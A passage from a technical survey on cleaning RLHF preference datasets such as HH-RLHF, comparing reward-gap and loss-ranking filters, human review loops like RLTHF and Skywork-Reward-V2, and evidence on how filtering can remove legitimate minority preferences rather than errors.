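Relabeling fully fixes a pair only when the original label was a mistake. The San Diego pair needs information about the user. A reviewer could relabel the e-book pair if the developer decided that quick answers take priority over clarifying questions, but that would be a new decision about how the model should behave. A pair with two weak answers calls for a tie, which a two-option label doesn't allow. The burglary pair needs a better response or should be removed from the dataset, because reversing its label would still train the model to prefer an answer that helps a burglar.

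Reviewers tend to agree about an obvious labeling mistake, so few mistakes will appear among the low-agreement pairs, and the 2% in the first row doesn't mean that mistakes are rare. Most should be among the 40 or so pairs in which the reviewers preferred the rejected response. The study gives no breakdown of those pairs, so it doesn't show how many a reviewer could repair by swapping the label.

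#### Two estimates of 25%

The reward models of Wang and colleagues scored the rejected response higher on average in about 25% of the HH-RLHF training pairs. The reviewers also preferred the rejected response in about 25% of the 160 pairs, but the models and reviewers may have disagreed with the original labels on mostly different pairs. If their judgments were independent, both would favor the rejected response in only about 10 of the 160 pairs.

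A large overlap between the models' flags and the labels worth reversing is less likely because some pairs contain two bad responses. A reward model has to score one response higher even if a person would consider both bad. Suppose the models scored the rejected response higher in half of the 40 pairs that the reviewers called "both are bad". Those 20 pairs would be half of the 40 with a negative gap, so at most half of the models' flags could be labels worth reversing.

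Reward gaps and human verdicts probably agree on which pairs are mislabeled more often than chance would predict. Yeh and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which disagreement between a committee of reward models and the original label helped identify human mistakes. To measure this agreement, a team would have to compare reward gaps with human verdicts on the same pairs.

### How often annotators agree

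*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's paper on the project that produced HH-RLHF, reports "poor average agreement" of about 63% between the company's researchers and its crowd workers. Guessing would give 50%. Anthropic had not selected the workers for agreement. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful, but as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out, it mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Someone who reviews HH-RLHF today therefore has no detailed standard for calling a label wrong.

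OpenAI found higher agreement when it collected data for InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group who produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time, even though only the first group had passed a screening test.

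Experts also disagree with one another. In OpenAI's earlier paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers agreed with one another on 73% of a set of comparisons and with the labelers on 77%. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on the pairs where OpenAI could test it.

An agreement rate is easy to mistake for an accuracy rate. If two people each pick the right response with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability:

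a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 63% then corresponds to an accuracy of about 75%, or one wrong label in four, and agreement of 73% to an accuracy of about 84%. But agreement would also be 63% if nobody made a mistake and every pair divided opinion about three to one, so we can't use the formula to tell labeling errors from real differences of opinion.

Clearer questions remove some of the disagreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers judged helpfulness and safety separately instead of giving one overall preference. Agreement rose from 61.7% on the overall preference to 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. A team reviewing flagged pairs could also record separate verdicts, which would show which criterion decided the label.

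### RLTHF: people label the doubtful pairs

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, built a complete review loop around the reward gap. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. The loop starts with pairs that have no labels and works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, picks the better response in every pair, using a description of the task and the customer's criteria.
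2. The team trains a reward model on these labels and sorts the pairs from the highest reward gap to the lowest. Plotted in this order, the gap drops steeply, levels off, then drops steeply again. The program locates both bends, which the researchers call the elbow and the knee.
3. The program takes the gap at the elbow, reverses its sign and uses the result as a cutoff. If the elbow is at a gap of 3, the program flips the label of every pair with a gap below −3.
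4. People label pairs from the cutoff onward, here starting at −3, until they have covered 4% of the data.
5. The team assembles a new training set. It includes the human labels, each repeated four times, and the machine-labeled pairs with high gaps. Early on it leaves out many pairs before the knee, where the machine's labels are less reliable, and it admits more of them in later rounds.
6. The team trains a new reward model on this set and returns to step 2.

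Step 3 saves human work on the assumption that a strongly negative gap almost always means a wrong label. Before the first round, people also check some pairs with high gaps, fewer than 0.1% of the data. If they often disagree with the machine on these pairs, the machine is not doing the intended task and its instructions need rewriting.

Xu and colleagues ran the loop on a random quarter of HH-RLHF and on a quarter of TL;DR, a set of paired summaries of Reddit posts. Six rounds on HH-RLHF used labels for about 9,700 pairs, which is 24% of the quarter and 6% of the full dataset. The final reward model then labeled the full dataset.

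On HH-RLHF, targeted human labels raised accuracy on test pairs from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6%. A new reward model trained on the full relabeled dataset reached 91.8%. On TL;DR, with human labels for 7% of the data, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, and the new reward model reached 89.6%. Per label, the targeted labels improved accuracy 15.9 times as much on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR as the same number of labels on randomly chosen pairs.

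Most of this gain depended on how the loop used the human labels. In a test that began with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the researchers neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful pairs, accuracy after five rounds was 75.8%, almost the same as the 75.7% they got with no human labels. The uncorrected machine labels evidently outweighed the corrections. Collecting the labels in rounds rather than all at once also raised accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points.

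#### Who supplied the "human" labels?

Xu and colleagues conclude that the loop matches full human annotation with 6 to 7% of the human labels. However, they simulated the human labeling by looking up labels in existing datasets, which they had already altered. They had trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped the label wherever the model gave the chosen response the lower score. This reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, and they used the result as the ground truth in every experiment.

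After this step, every label agrees with the reward model that did the flipping. The "human" standard is therefore a reward model's ranking of the responses, which should be much easier for another reward model to learn than the judgments of many different people. The accuracy figures suggest that it was. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained a newer language model with DPO on nearly all the HH-RLHF training pairs, and it matched only 68.5% of the original test labels. RLTHF's 91.8% is well above both that figure and the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers.

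The RLTHF paper explains that the labels were flipped because mistakes in the original labels get mixed up with the difficult pairs that RLTHF sends to people, so the loop would have collected wrong answers and passed them on to later rounds. That is a fair reason for not using the original labels unchanged, but the same thing might happen with real reviewers' mistakes, since Step 5 repeats each human label four times, including any that are wrong.

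A second set of results depends less on the altered labels. The researchers trained language models on each version of the data with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another company's model, then compared each model's responses from before and after DPO. The table gives the share of comparisons the DPO-trained model won.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
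| GPT-4o, with human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

Flipping improved the HH-RLHF model by 4.7 points, so it probably corrected more labels than it spoiled, at least in Claude's judgment. RLTHF did better. The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's, which is that a few thousand well-chosen answers from a consistent source are enough to reproduce most of that source's preferences. To find out whether a panel of people is consistent enough, a team would have to hire reviewers for those 9,700 pairs and test the result against pairs that several other people had judged.

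### Skywork-Reward-V2: searching near known errors

The company Skywork AI paid reviewers. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. The team used the resulting labels, roughly 100,000 at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 each, to clean a collection of 40 million public preference pairs.

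The loop keeps two sets of labels. People verify the gold set, which serves for testing, and language models label the much larger silver set, which serves for training. In each of eight rounds, the team trains a reward model on the silver set and tests it on the gold set. For every gold pair, it computes the probability p = σ(gap) that the model gives to the verified label. It then retrieves the k most similar pairs from the unverified pool:

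k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

If the reward gap on a gold pair is 0.85, then p is 0.70 and the program retrieves three similar pairs (8 × 0.30 = 2.4, rounded up). It retrieves one pair if p is 0.95, four if p is just above 0.5, and eight if the model prefers the wrong response.

Unlike ordinary loss ranking, this method uses the model's failure on a verified pair to find similar pairs, whatever their own losses. It can therefore find wrong labels that the model has learned to predict, but only if the gold set contains a similar case.

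Several language models then judge the retrieved pairs, using instructions that include up to eight similar pairs with human-verified labels as examples. The program combines the models' answers into new labels, which go into the silver set. People add more verified pairs to the gold set, and the next round begins.

#### What the reviewers do

Reviewers see the conversation, both responses and a set of notes written by language models. The notes give the type of task, whether the preference is objective, how controversial it is, what a good response should offer and how to judge this pair. In a check of 500 items, people accepted 87.4% of the objectivity labels and 90.6% of the controversy levels.

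Reviewers must use a search engine to check factual claims, and they have a language model run any code. They may consult other language models but must make the decision themselves. Each judgment takes between ten seconds and five minutes.

To speed up the work, the team had language models mark many responses as correct or incorrect before the reviewers read them, which risks the anchoring discussed earlier. The team also prioritized objective pairs with little controversy and discarded a pair if the reviewer could not tell which response was better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol may miss minority preferences. The protocol suits a team that wants clear training examples, but it removes many of the pairs people would disagree about.

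#### What the human work contributed

Liu and colleagues tested three versions of the review on separate but similar sets of pairs, using the same annotators. They then measured how well the resulting reward models did on public benchmarks.

| Review procedure | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Reviewers see only the conversation and responses | 71.4 |
| Reviewers also see the notes | 72.1 |
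| Full procedure, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

The first gain, 0.4 points, may not be a real improvement, because models trained on the three sets before the review already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain from the full procedure is much larger. Reading two responses and picking one adds little to labels of this kind, but checking the facts helps.

In another test from the first round, filtering by language models alone improved the score by 0.1 points, and showing them similar human-verified pairs added another 0.9. Human review improved the score by 2.3 points. The advantage of human guidance grew over later rounds. After eight rounds, a reward model trained on the filtered pairs scored 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 without it, compared with 72.2 for unfiltered data. Adding the rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the score to 83.0 with human guidance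 but only to 74.5 without it.

The most direct evidence on flagged pairs comes from a human check of the project's automated second stage. In that stage, the team used two reward models to choose which of the remaining millions of pairs to keep and which to flip. One was the best model from the review rounds, and the other was the gold model, trained only on human-verified pairs. The team then had people judge random samples of the kept and flipped pairs, and repeated the test with two of the company's earlier reward models.

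| Reward models making the decision | People agreed with the kept label | People agreed with the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Earlier model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Both earlier models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the review rounds | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best model and gold model together | 86% | 92% |

The 92% agreement may explain why flipping labels helped here, although removing pairs usually worked better in PrefCleanBench. A team without a reward model trained on verified pairs will probably get results closer to the upper rows of the table.

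The 92% figure does not apply directly to HH-RLHF. The second stage contained no pairs originally labeled by people, so most of the labels the models overrode were automatic. Liu and colleagues also don't report the sample sizes. If the reviewers followed the same rules as the people who built the gold set, some of their agreement with the gold model comes from those shared rules.

### Few direct checks in 2026

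Few studies published in 2026 have had experts inspect flagged preference pairs and count the wrong labels. In the largest recent audit of HH-RLHF, Song and colleagues used a language model for that step. They first measured how a model's confidence in each pair's label changed after the model saw a similar pair and that second pair's label. They flagged the 8,500 training pairs with the most unusual changes, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each with the similar pair that contradicted it most. Gemini judged 32.4% of the flagged pairs faulty, against 14.9% of randomly chosen pairs.

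Some flagged pairs had labels that looked normal until the model was given similar pairs. Filters that scored each pair alone missed over 99% of these pairs.

The choice of judge made a large difference. When Song and colleagues repeated the audit on the test set, Gemini confirmed 191 errors, but models from two other companies both agreed with it on only 38 of them. The researchers say the models differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong. Without human verdicts, we can't tell which level of strictness was right.

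Model judges seem least dependable on close comparisons. *VA-Judger* (2026), a paper on a reward model for videos with sound, reports a pilot in which Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on only 60% of 200 pairs of clips of similar overall quality. The researchers therefore had people label all 9,146 such pairs.

Other projects have people approve pairs before release. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, annotators with legal knowledge wrote a list of criteria for each question. A program or a language model scored the responses, and an annotator checked each resulting pair against the criteria. The set kept only pairs where the annotator agreed with the automatic ranking. The written criteria give reviewers the standard that HH-RLHF lacks, but the procedure drops disputed pairs without determining whether the automatic label was wrong.

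A small study of grammar correction comes closer to a direct test. For *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people judged 50 pairs that the researchers had kept because three language models agreed on the label, and 50 they had discarded because the models split two to one. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Human verdict | Kept pairs | Discarded pairs |
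|---|---|---|
| Consensus for the label | 24 | 11 |
| Consensus against the label | 7 | 8 |
| No consensus | 19 | 31 |

The discarded group contained only one more label that people clearly rejected. Most of the difference came from pairs on which the four people could not agree either.

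## When high loss marks disagreement and not error

A preference pair that people disagree about can have a high loss even though neither label is wrong. Suppose a developer collects labels on many similar pairs, each with a brief answer A and a longer answer B, and 70% of people prefer A. A perfectly calibrated reward model gives A a probability of 0.7. The loss is 0.36 on a label for A (−ln 0.7) and 1.20 on a label for B (−ln 0.3). Ranking by loss therefore puts every label for B above every label for A, although nobody made a mistake.

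If the team removes the 30% of labels with the highest loss, it deletes every label for B, and the remaining data look as if everyone prefers A. Smaller cuts also skew the data toward A. The last column shows the reward gap that a well-trained model would learn from the remaining labels.

| Labels removed, out of 100 | Labels left for A | Labels left for B | Share for A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
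| 0 | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 70 | 20 | 78% | 1.25 |
| 20 | 70 | 10 | 87.5% | 1.95 |
| 30 | 70 | 0 | 100% | grows without limit |

The score used in active label cleaning, cross-entropy minus entropy, partly accounts for disagreement. If the model predicts a 70/30 split between A and B, the entropy is 0.61, so a label for B scores 1.20 − 0.61 = 0.59. A plain error on a pair where the model is 98% sure of the other response has a loss of 3.91 and an entropy of only 0.10, so it scores 3.81. Subtracting the entropy roughly halves the score of the contested label but barely changes that of the error. With two options, loss alone would also rank the error first, but the wider gap between the scores makes it easier to choose a cutoff.

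Both scores work here only because the model's probability reflects the division of opinion. If an overconfident model also gives A a probability of 0.98 on the contested pairs, a label for B has the same loss (3.91) and corrected score (3.81) as the plain error, and no formula based on that probability alone can distinguish the two.

An overconfident model can fill the review list with labels that reflect disagreement rather than error. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs with one label each. People split 70 to 30 on 3,000 of them, and the other 7,000 are clear, but 2% of their labels are wrong. That makes 140 mistakes and about 900 sincere labels for the less popular response. A calibrated model ranks the 140 mistakes at the top of the list. A model that assigns 98% probability to the more popular response in every pair gives all of these roughly 1,040 labels the same loss, and only 13%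 of them are mistakes.

### How often preferences diverge

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people judged every pair of responses. In MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs), four annotators recorded which response they preferred and whether it was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs), three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a difference of at least 2 points as a significant preference. They called a pair diverging if the annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference.

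By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

The HelpSteer2 figure includes pairs that are missing from the original public release. The developers dropped pairs with high disagreement from that release, leaving only about 10,000, and published average scores instead of each annotator's own. A team that ranks the original release by loss is therefore working with data that already lacks many of the contested cases.

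To find out why people disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
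|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes the server and the other acts as one | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | A numbered list or headings to compare two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Style: taste | Two nonsense poems containing a bean recipe | 14% | 22% |
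| Style: complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat for different readers | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal: safety | Whether to describe physical punishment of pets | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: ability | Whether to attempt a garbled equation | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal: comply or refuse | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal: two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
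| Errors in a response | A false answer to a question about number theory | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotation errors. They report that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt play a part in more than 75% of disagreements. Length was the most common cause in both datasets.

The last row counts faults in the responses, so it doesn't show what share of the labels were careless. One annotator may have missed a false statement that another caught, which a reviewer could settle by checking the facts. But two annotators may also have noticed the same fault and disagreed about how much it mattered.

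The list has no category for carelessness. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, so if an annotator clicked at random on the two necklace answers, the result would look like a disagreement about length. The table shows that there was usually a sensible reason to disagree, but not that the annotators disagreed for that reason.

A figure like 39% doesn't rule out ordinary slips either. If four annotators judge pairs with a clear answer, and each independently picks the wrong response 10% of the time, they will disagree on about 34% of the pairs (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴). Sharp splits are harder to explain this way, because someone has to record a strong preference for the wrong response. The 11% and 15% are therefore better evidence of real differences of opinion than the headline figures.

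### Reward models are decisive anyway

A reward model that reflected these divisions would give the two responses in a contested pair similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models based on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) did this, using the Bradley–Terry loss for some and regression to predict the annotators' scores for others. They trained each kind both on aggregated labels, which combine the annotators' judgments into one, and on every annotator's label separately, then tested the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

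For the regression model trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated scores, the average difference between its scores for the two responses was:

| Annotators' judgments | Average difference in score |
|---|---|
| Agreed on the better response | 1.57 |
| Agreed on a tie | 0.86 |
| Diverging, all | 1.22 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

The researchers say the differences on diverging pairs are similar to those on agreed ones. This slightly overstates the similarity for this model, because 1.22 lies halfway between the figures for agreed ties and agreed preferences. Still, the model was more decisive when the annotators were sharply divided than on diverging pairs in general, which is the opposite of what a team would want.

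They also measured how well a small score difference identifies the significantly diverging pairs. The table gives the AUC, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Training labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Aggregated | 45.8% | 48.2% |
| Bradley–Terry | All annotators | 43.8% | 48.9% |
| Regression | Aggregated | not tested | 48.8% |
| Regression | All annotators | not tested | 48.1% |

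Every result is slightly worse than guessing. The models had learned something about preferences, since they matched individual annotators' choices on 65 to 68% of pairs, but they were not useful for predicting when people would disagree. Distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each response, did better, with AUCs of up to 64.8%.

Training on every annotator's label pulls the model toward a probability of 0.75, not 1, when the vote is three to one. In MultiPref, this training also made the Bradley–Terry model less confident where people agreed, so the lower confidence doesn't help to pick out the contested pairs. The average probability the model gave the response it rated higher fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed preferences, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on agreed ties.

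#### Evidence from toxic language

Text classifiers give more direct evidence that contested labels have high losses. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on the aggregated labels of three datasets of offensive or hateful social media posts. For each post, they computed the average probability of the given label during training, which is called confidence in dataset cartography. Confidence was lower where annotators disagreed more, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 between confidence and agreement. Agreement therefore accounts for roughly 14 to 20% of the variation in confidence. That is enough to place many contested posts among the most suspicious in a ranking, though many other factors also affect a post's position.

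This doesn't necessarily conflict with the reward-model results, because the two studies measure different things. Anand and colleagues measured the probability of the label in the dataset, while Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly a model favors whichever response it prefers. A model can give the dataset's label a low probability and still have a strong preference, if it confidently favors the other response. This is the worst case for loss ranking, which then can't distinguish a contested label from a mistake.

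Anand and colleagues also trained a model that predicts each annotator's label separately. On posts where the ordinary classifier gave the majority label a confidence below 0.5, the new model was more confident about votes against the majority than about votes for it. They take this as evidence that minority votes contain information that is lost in aggregation. That is plausible, but these posts were selected because a classifier gave the majority label low confidence, and with an average of two to five votes per post, some of the majority labels may have been wrong.

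### Human label variation

The dispute over what to do with such labels is older than preference training. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels. These differences may arise because an example is ambiguous, because annotators see it differently, or because several answers are correct. The term excludes errors, such as lapses of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold. Two people who choose different answers to "Is this comment toxic?" may both be giving their best judgment. That is much less likely when they differ on whether a photograph contains a bird.

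Plank divides the methods for handling label variation into those that resolve it and those that embrace it. The first group takes a majority vote or filters out examples with low agreement, while the second trains on the individual labels, or on their distribution alongside a single label. Loss ranking followed by automatic removal is a form of filtering, but it doesn't need several labels per example, so it can remove one side of a disagreement without anyone seeing the disagreement. Plank objects that filtering wastes data and can make models worse, but also calls separating errors from real variation an important open challenge.

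An earlier paper, *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015), takes the more radical position that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and is most closely related to agreement and consensus. Aroyo and Welty propose replacing the single correct label with "crowd truth", the range of reasonable interpretations that appears when many people label the same item.

In preference data, a label that rewards a medical answer with the wrong dose is a mistake, however many people chose it. But people can reasonably disagree about whether the answer should contain two caveats or six. A single preference label often combines judgments of both kinds, so a blanket rule for or against filtering is hard to defend.

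Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, extend the argument to preference data. They hold that developers should preserve variation as an end in itself (the meaning of *Selbstzweck*) because it reflects the plurality of human values, whether or not it improves a model. They want datasets to include each annotator's labels and, where possible, background information about the annotators. This is a moral argument, so a finding that filtering raises benchmark scores would not refute it. Preserving that plurality also depends on whom the annotators represent, since keeping every label from a narrow group preserves only that group's variation.

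### The case for filtering

The strongest practical reason to filter is that people often contradict themselves. In their survey *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite an experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. We can learn little about two people's values from a disagreement between them if either might have answered differently on another day.

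This happens in preference data too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines PRISM, a dataset of conversations where people from many countries scored language models' responses. In 44 cases, the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The largest gap was 90 points. The study selected these cases for their large differences, so they can't be used to estimate how often people score inconsistently, but they show that some labels do not record a stable preference.

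For *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), an expert read posts on which annotators disagreed and judged whether the minority label was a valid view. In EDOS, a dataset about sexism, the expert judged 76% of the disagreements valid and 24% noise, with sarcasm as one of the main causes of the noise. Removing every minority label from such data would mostly discard defensible opinions, though keeping them all would also keep many mistakes. The proportions may be quite different for less divisive subjects, such as requests about code or travel.

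Filtering can also be accurate when the reference labels are good. Liu and colleagues had people check the labels that their filter reversed in building Skywork-Reward-V2, and they agreed with the reversals at a high rate. But the project's reviewers had prioritized uncontroversial pairs, so this result is weak evidence that filtering is accurate on pairs people disagree about.

The other argument is that training has to lead to a single decision, because a language model can't send everyone both a short and a long answer and let them choose. Xu, Santosh and Plank accept that a single decision is sometimes unavoidable and compare this to a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote but also records dissenting opinions. A developer can likewise make brief answers the default and keep the labels of the people who wanted longer ones.

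Developers may also have good reason to overrule a sincere preference. An annotator who prefers the more detailed burglary plan may have chosen it deliberately, but few people would want a model to follow that preference. Overruling it is a decision about how the model should behave. If the team records it as an error correction, nobody can later find the decision or argue with it.

Dropping a contested pair altogether is milder than dropping only its less popular labels, because it leaves the disagreement out of the data instead of misrepresenting it. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark and dataset for reward models that handle several kinds of media, removed 15% of its samples because the annotators could not reach a consensus. This is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs answers that can be marked. To drop contested pairs with loss ranking, a team would need more than one label per pair,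 or a model that can recognize the contested pairs.

### Whose labels does a filter remove?

The available evidence is indirect. No published study appears to have removed the pairs with the highest loss from a preference dataset and reported how many labels each group of annotators lost. Yeh and Li warned of the risk to minority viewpoints but did not measure it.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement. It tested how often two general-purpose reward models preferred the same response as PRISM participants in seven countries.

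| Country | Agreement, OpenAssistant model | Agreement, Tülu 3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Chile | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 61.6% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 68.8% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 62.7% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 63.4% |

Using the Tülu 3 reward model to remove every pair with a negative reward gap would discard about 48% of the Mexican participants' pairs and 31% of the Canadians'. With the OpenAssistant model, South Africans would lose the smallest share, so the choice of reward model partly determines whose labels are removed.

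These figures can't establish that the filter would remove cultural differences. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the Mexican pairs may have covered harder topics or included more pairs of similar quality. The samples are also small. A country needed just over 20 participants to be included, and 15% of them went into the test set, so some of the figures may depend on a handful of people. There is also no majority figure for comparison, because Oh and colleagues left out the United States and Britain, whose views they treat as the majority's.

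Their method reverses the usual filter by favoring the pairs on which the general reward model disagrees with the country's participants, because these should show what is distinctive about that country. It gives less weight to a pair the further its gap falls below zero. With the OpenAssistant model, training on the 58% of pairs selected this way gave an average accuracy of 63.7%, against 60.3% for the same number of random pairs. If the high-loss pairs had been mostly mistakes, favoring them should have lowered accuracy. The evidence is mixed, though, because with Tülu 3, selection and weighting together did slightly worse than ordinary training on all the pairs.

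#### Filtering by viewpoint

Zhang and colleagues tested a language-model judge on prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data where people disagreed and one response complied while the other refused. The judge preferred the complying response in 68% of these comparisons and the refusal in 18%, and rated the rest as ties. If a team used this judge to review flagged pairs and deleted every label that contradicted its choice, the team would delete the votes for refusing in 68% of the comparisons, but the votes for complying in only 18%. The cleaned dataset would show much more support for complying than the annotators had expressed.

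Using several reward models may not remove such a lean, because the models can share it. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven public reward models score the possible answers to American opinion-survey questions, then compared the scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. The order was most consistent for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and much less so for ethnicity (0.3). Survey answers are not preference pairs, but the result is a reason for caution about the vote of six outside models that did best in Yeh and Li's comparison.

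#### Filtering by demographic group

In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) ran cleanlab on five datasets about income, credit and heart disease. In most comparisons by sex, race or age, it flagged a larger share of the labels in the privileged group than in the disadvantaged one. The disadvantaged group's labels may not be more accurate, though. The researchers had no verified labels, and they suspect that cleanlab mainly finds the kinds of error that affect the majority.

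Flipping the flagged labels usually made the models more accurate. It also tended to narrow the gap between groups in recall (here, the share of deserving people the model accepts) but widen the gap in precision (the share of accepted people who deserve it), so whether it made the models fairer depended on the measure. These labels record facts, such as whether someone has heart disease, so the study can't show what would happen if the labels recorded opinions.

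Demographic groups may also be the wrong categories for preference data. Xu and Jurgens note that background does not consistently explain how people label less socially charged material, and that moral values can predict judgments of offensiveness better than geography does. A filter could remove the same share of labels from every country and still remove most of the labels from people who prefer short answers.

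#### Filtering out whole annotators

Some teams remove annotators instead of individual labels, often the annotators who disagree most with everyone else. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such filters on two datasets in which earlier checks had identified the spammers, people who answer without doing the task properly. In one dataset, 123 annotators, including 19 spammers, rated the safety of conversations. The other is a survey of 207 crowd workers, including 40 spammers.

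The filters often removed sincere annotators with unusual opinions instead of spammers. On the survey, no filter ever classified annotators more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer. Once a filter had removed more than about 5% of the annotators, the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine annotators, even though spammers made up 15 to 19% of the total.

The filters failed partly because they were designed on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most of the real spammers were statistically indistinguishable from other annotators, and the few who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who always gives the most common answer often agrees with the majority, so a filter based on agreement may keep that person and remove a careful dissenter. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns that models that predict each annotator's labels could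 be misused similarly, because these models make it easy to identify and exclude people who often differ from the majority.

Checks on the quality of an annotator's work avoid mistaking disagreement for error. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced a preference dataset called Community Alignment, used attention tests and asked annotators to explain a sample of their choices in writing. It removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed these checks, for example by pasting in the same explanation or apparently having an AI tool write it. An annotator with a rare preference can pass the written explanation check by giving a sensible reason for that preference.

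## Telling mistakes from legitimate disagreement

A label with a high loss may be a mistake or a sincere minority view. To find out which, a team needs more evidence from other people or from the annotator who gave the label.

### Collecting more labels

The simplest test is to have several people label the same item and see whether only a few disagree with the rest. If 19 out of 20 people prefer one response, the twentieth probably made a mistake or has a very unusual view.

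Most teams can afford only a few labels per item, which is rarely enough to tell mistakes from legitimate disagreement. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on one preference pair, while on another everyone prefers the same response but picks the wrong one by mistake 10% of the time. With five labels each, the contested pair has a 39% chance of a four-to-one split and the clear pair has a 33% chance, so a single dissenting label barely helps distinguish them. With 20 labels, two or fewer people dissent on 68% of clear pairs but only 4% of contested ones.

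A label that only one annotator chose can also be correct. In the ImageNet review, most crowd workers called a camel spider a scorpion, so a lone worker who labeled it correctly would have seemed mistaken.

Some disagreement arises only because annotators have to pick one best response. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence date, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. The researchers asked 20 Malaysian participants whether responses were acceptable and why, with three participants judging three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two participants.

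That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The participants accepted 65% of all the responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of the prompts would have met the same standard. But the question is useful because it lets people record that both responses are fine.

### Asking for reasons and judging them later

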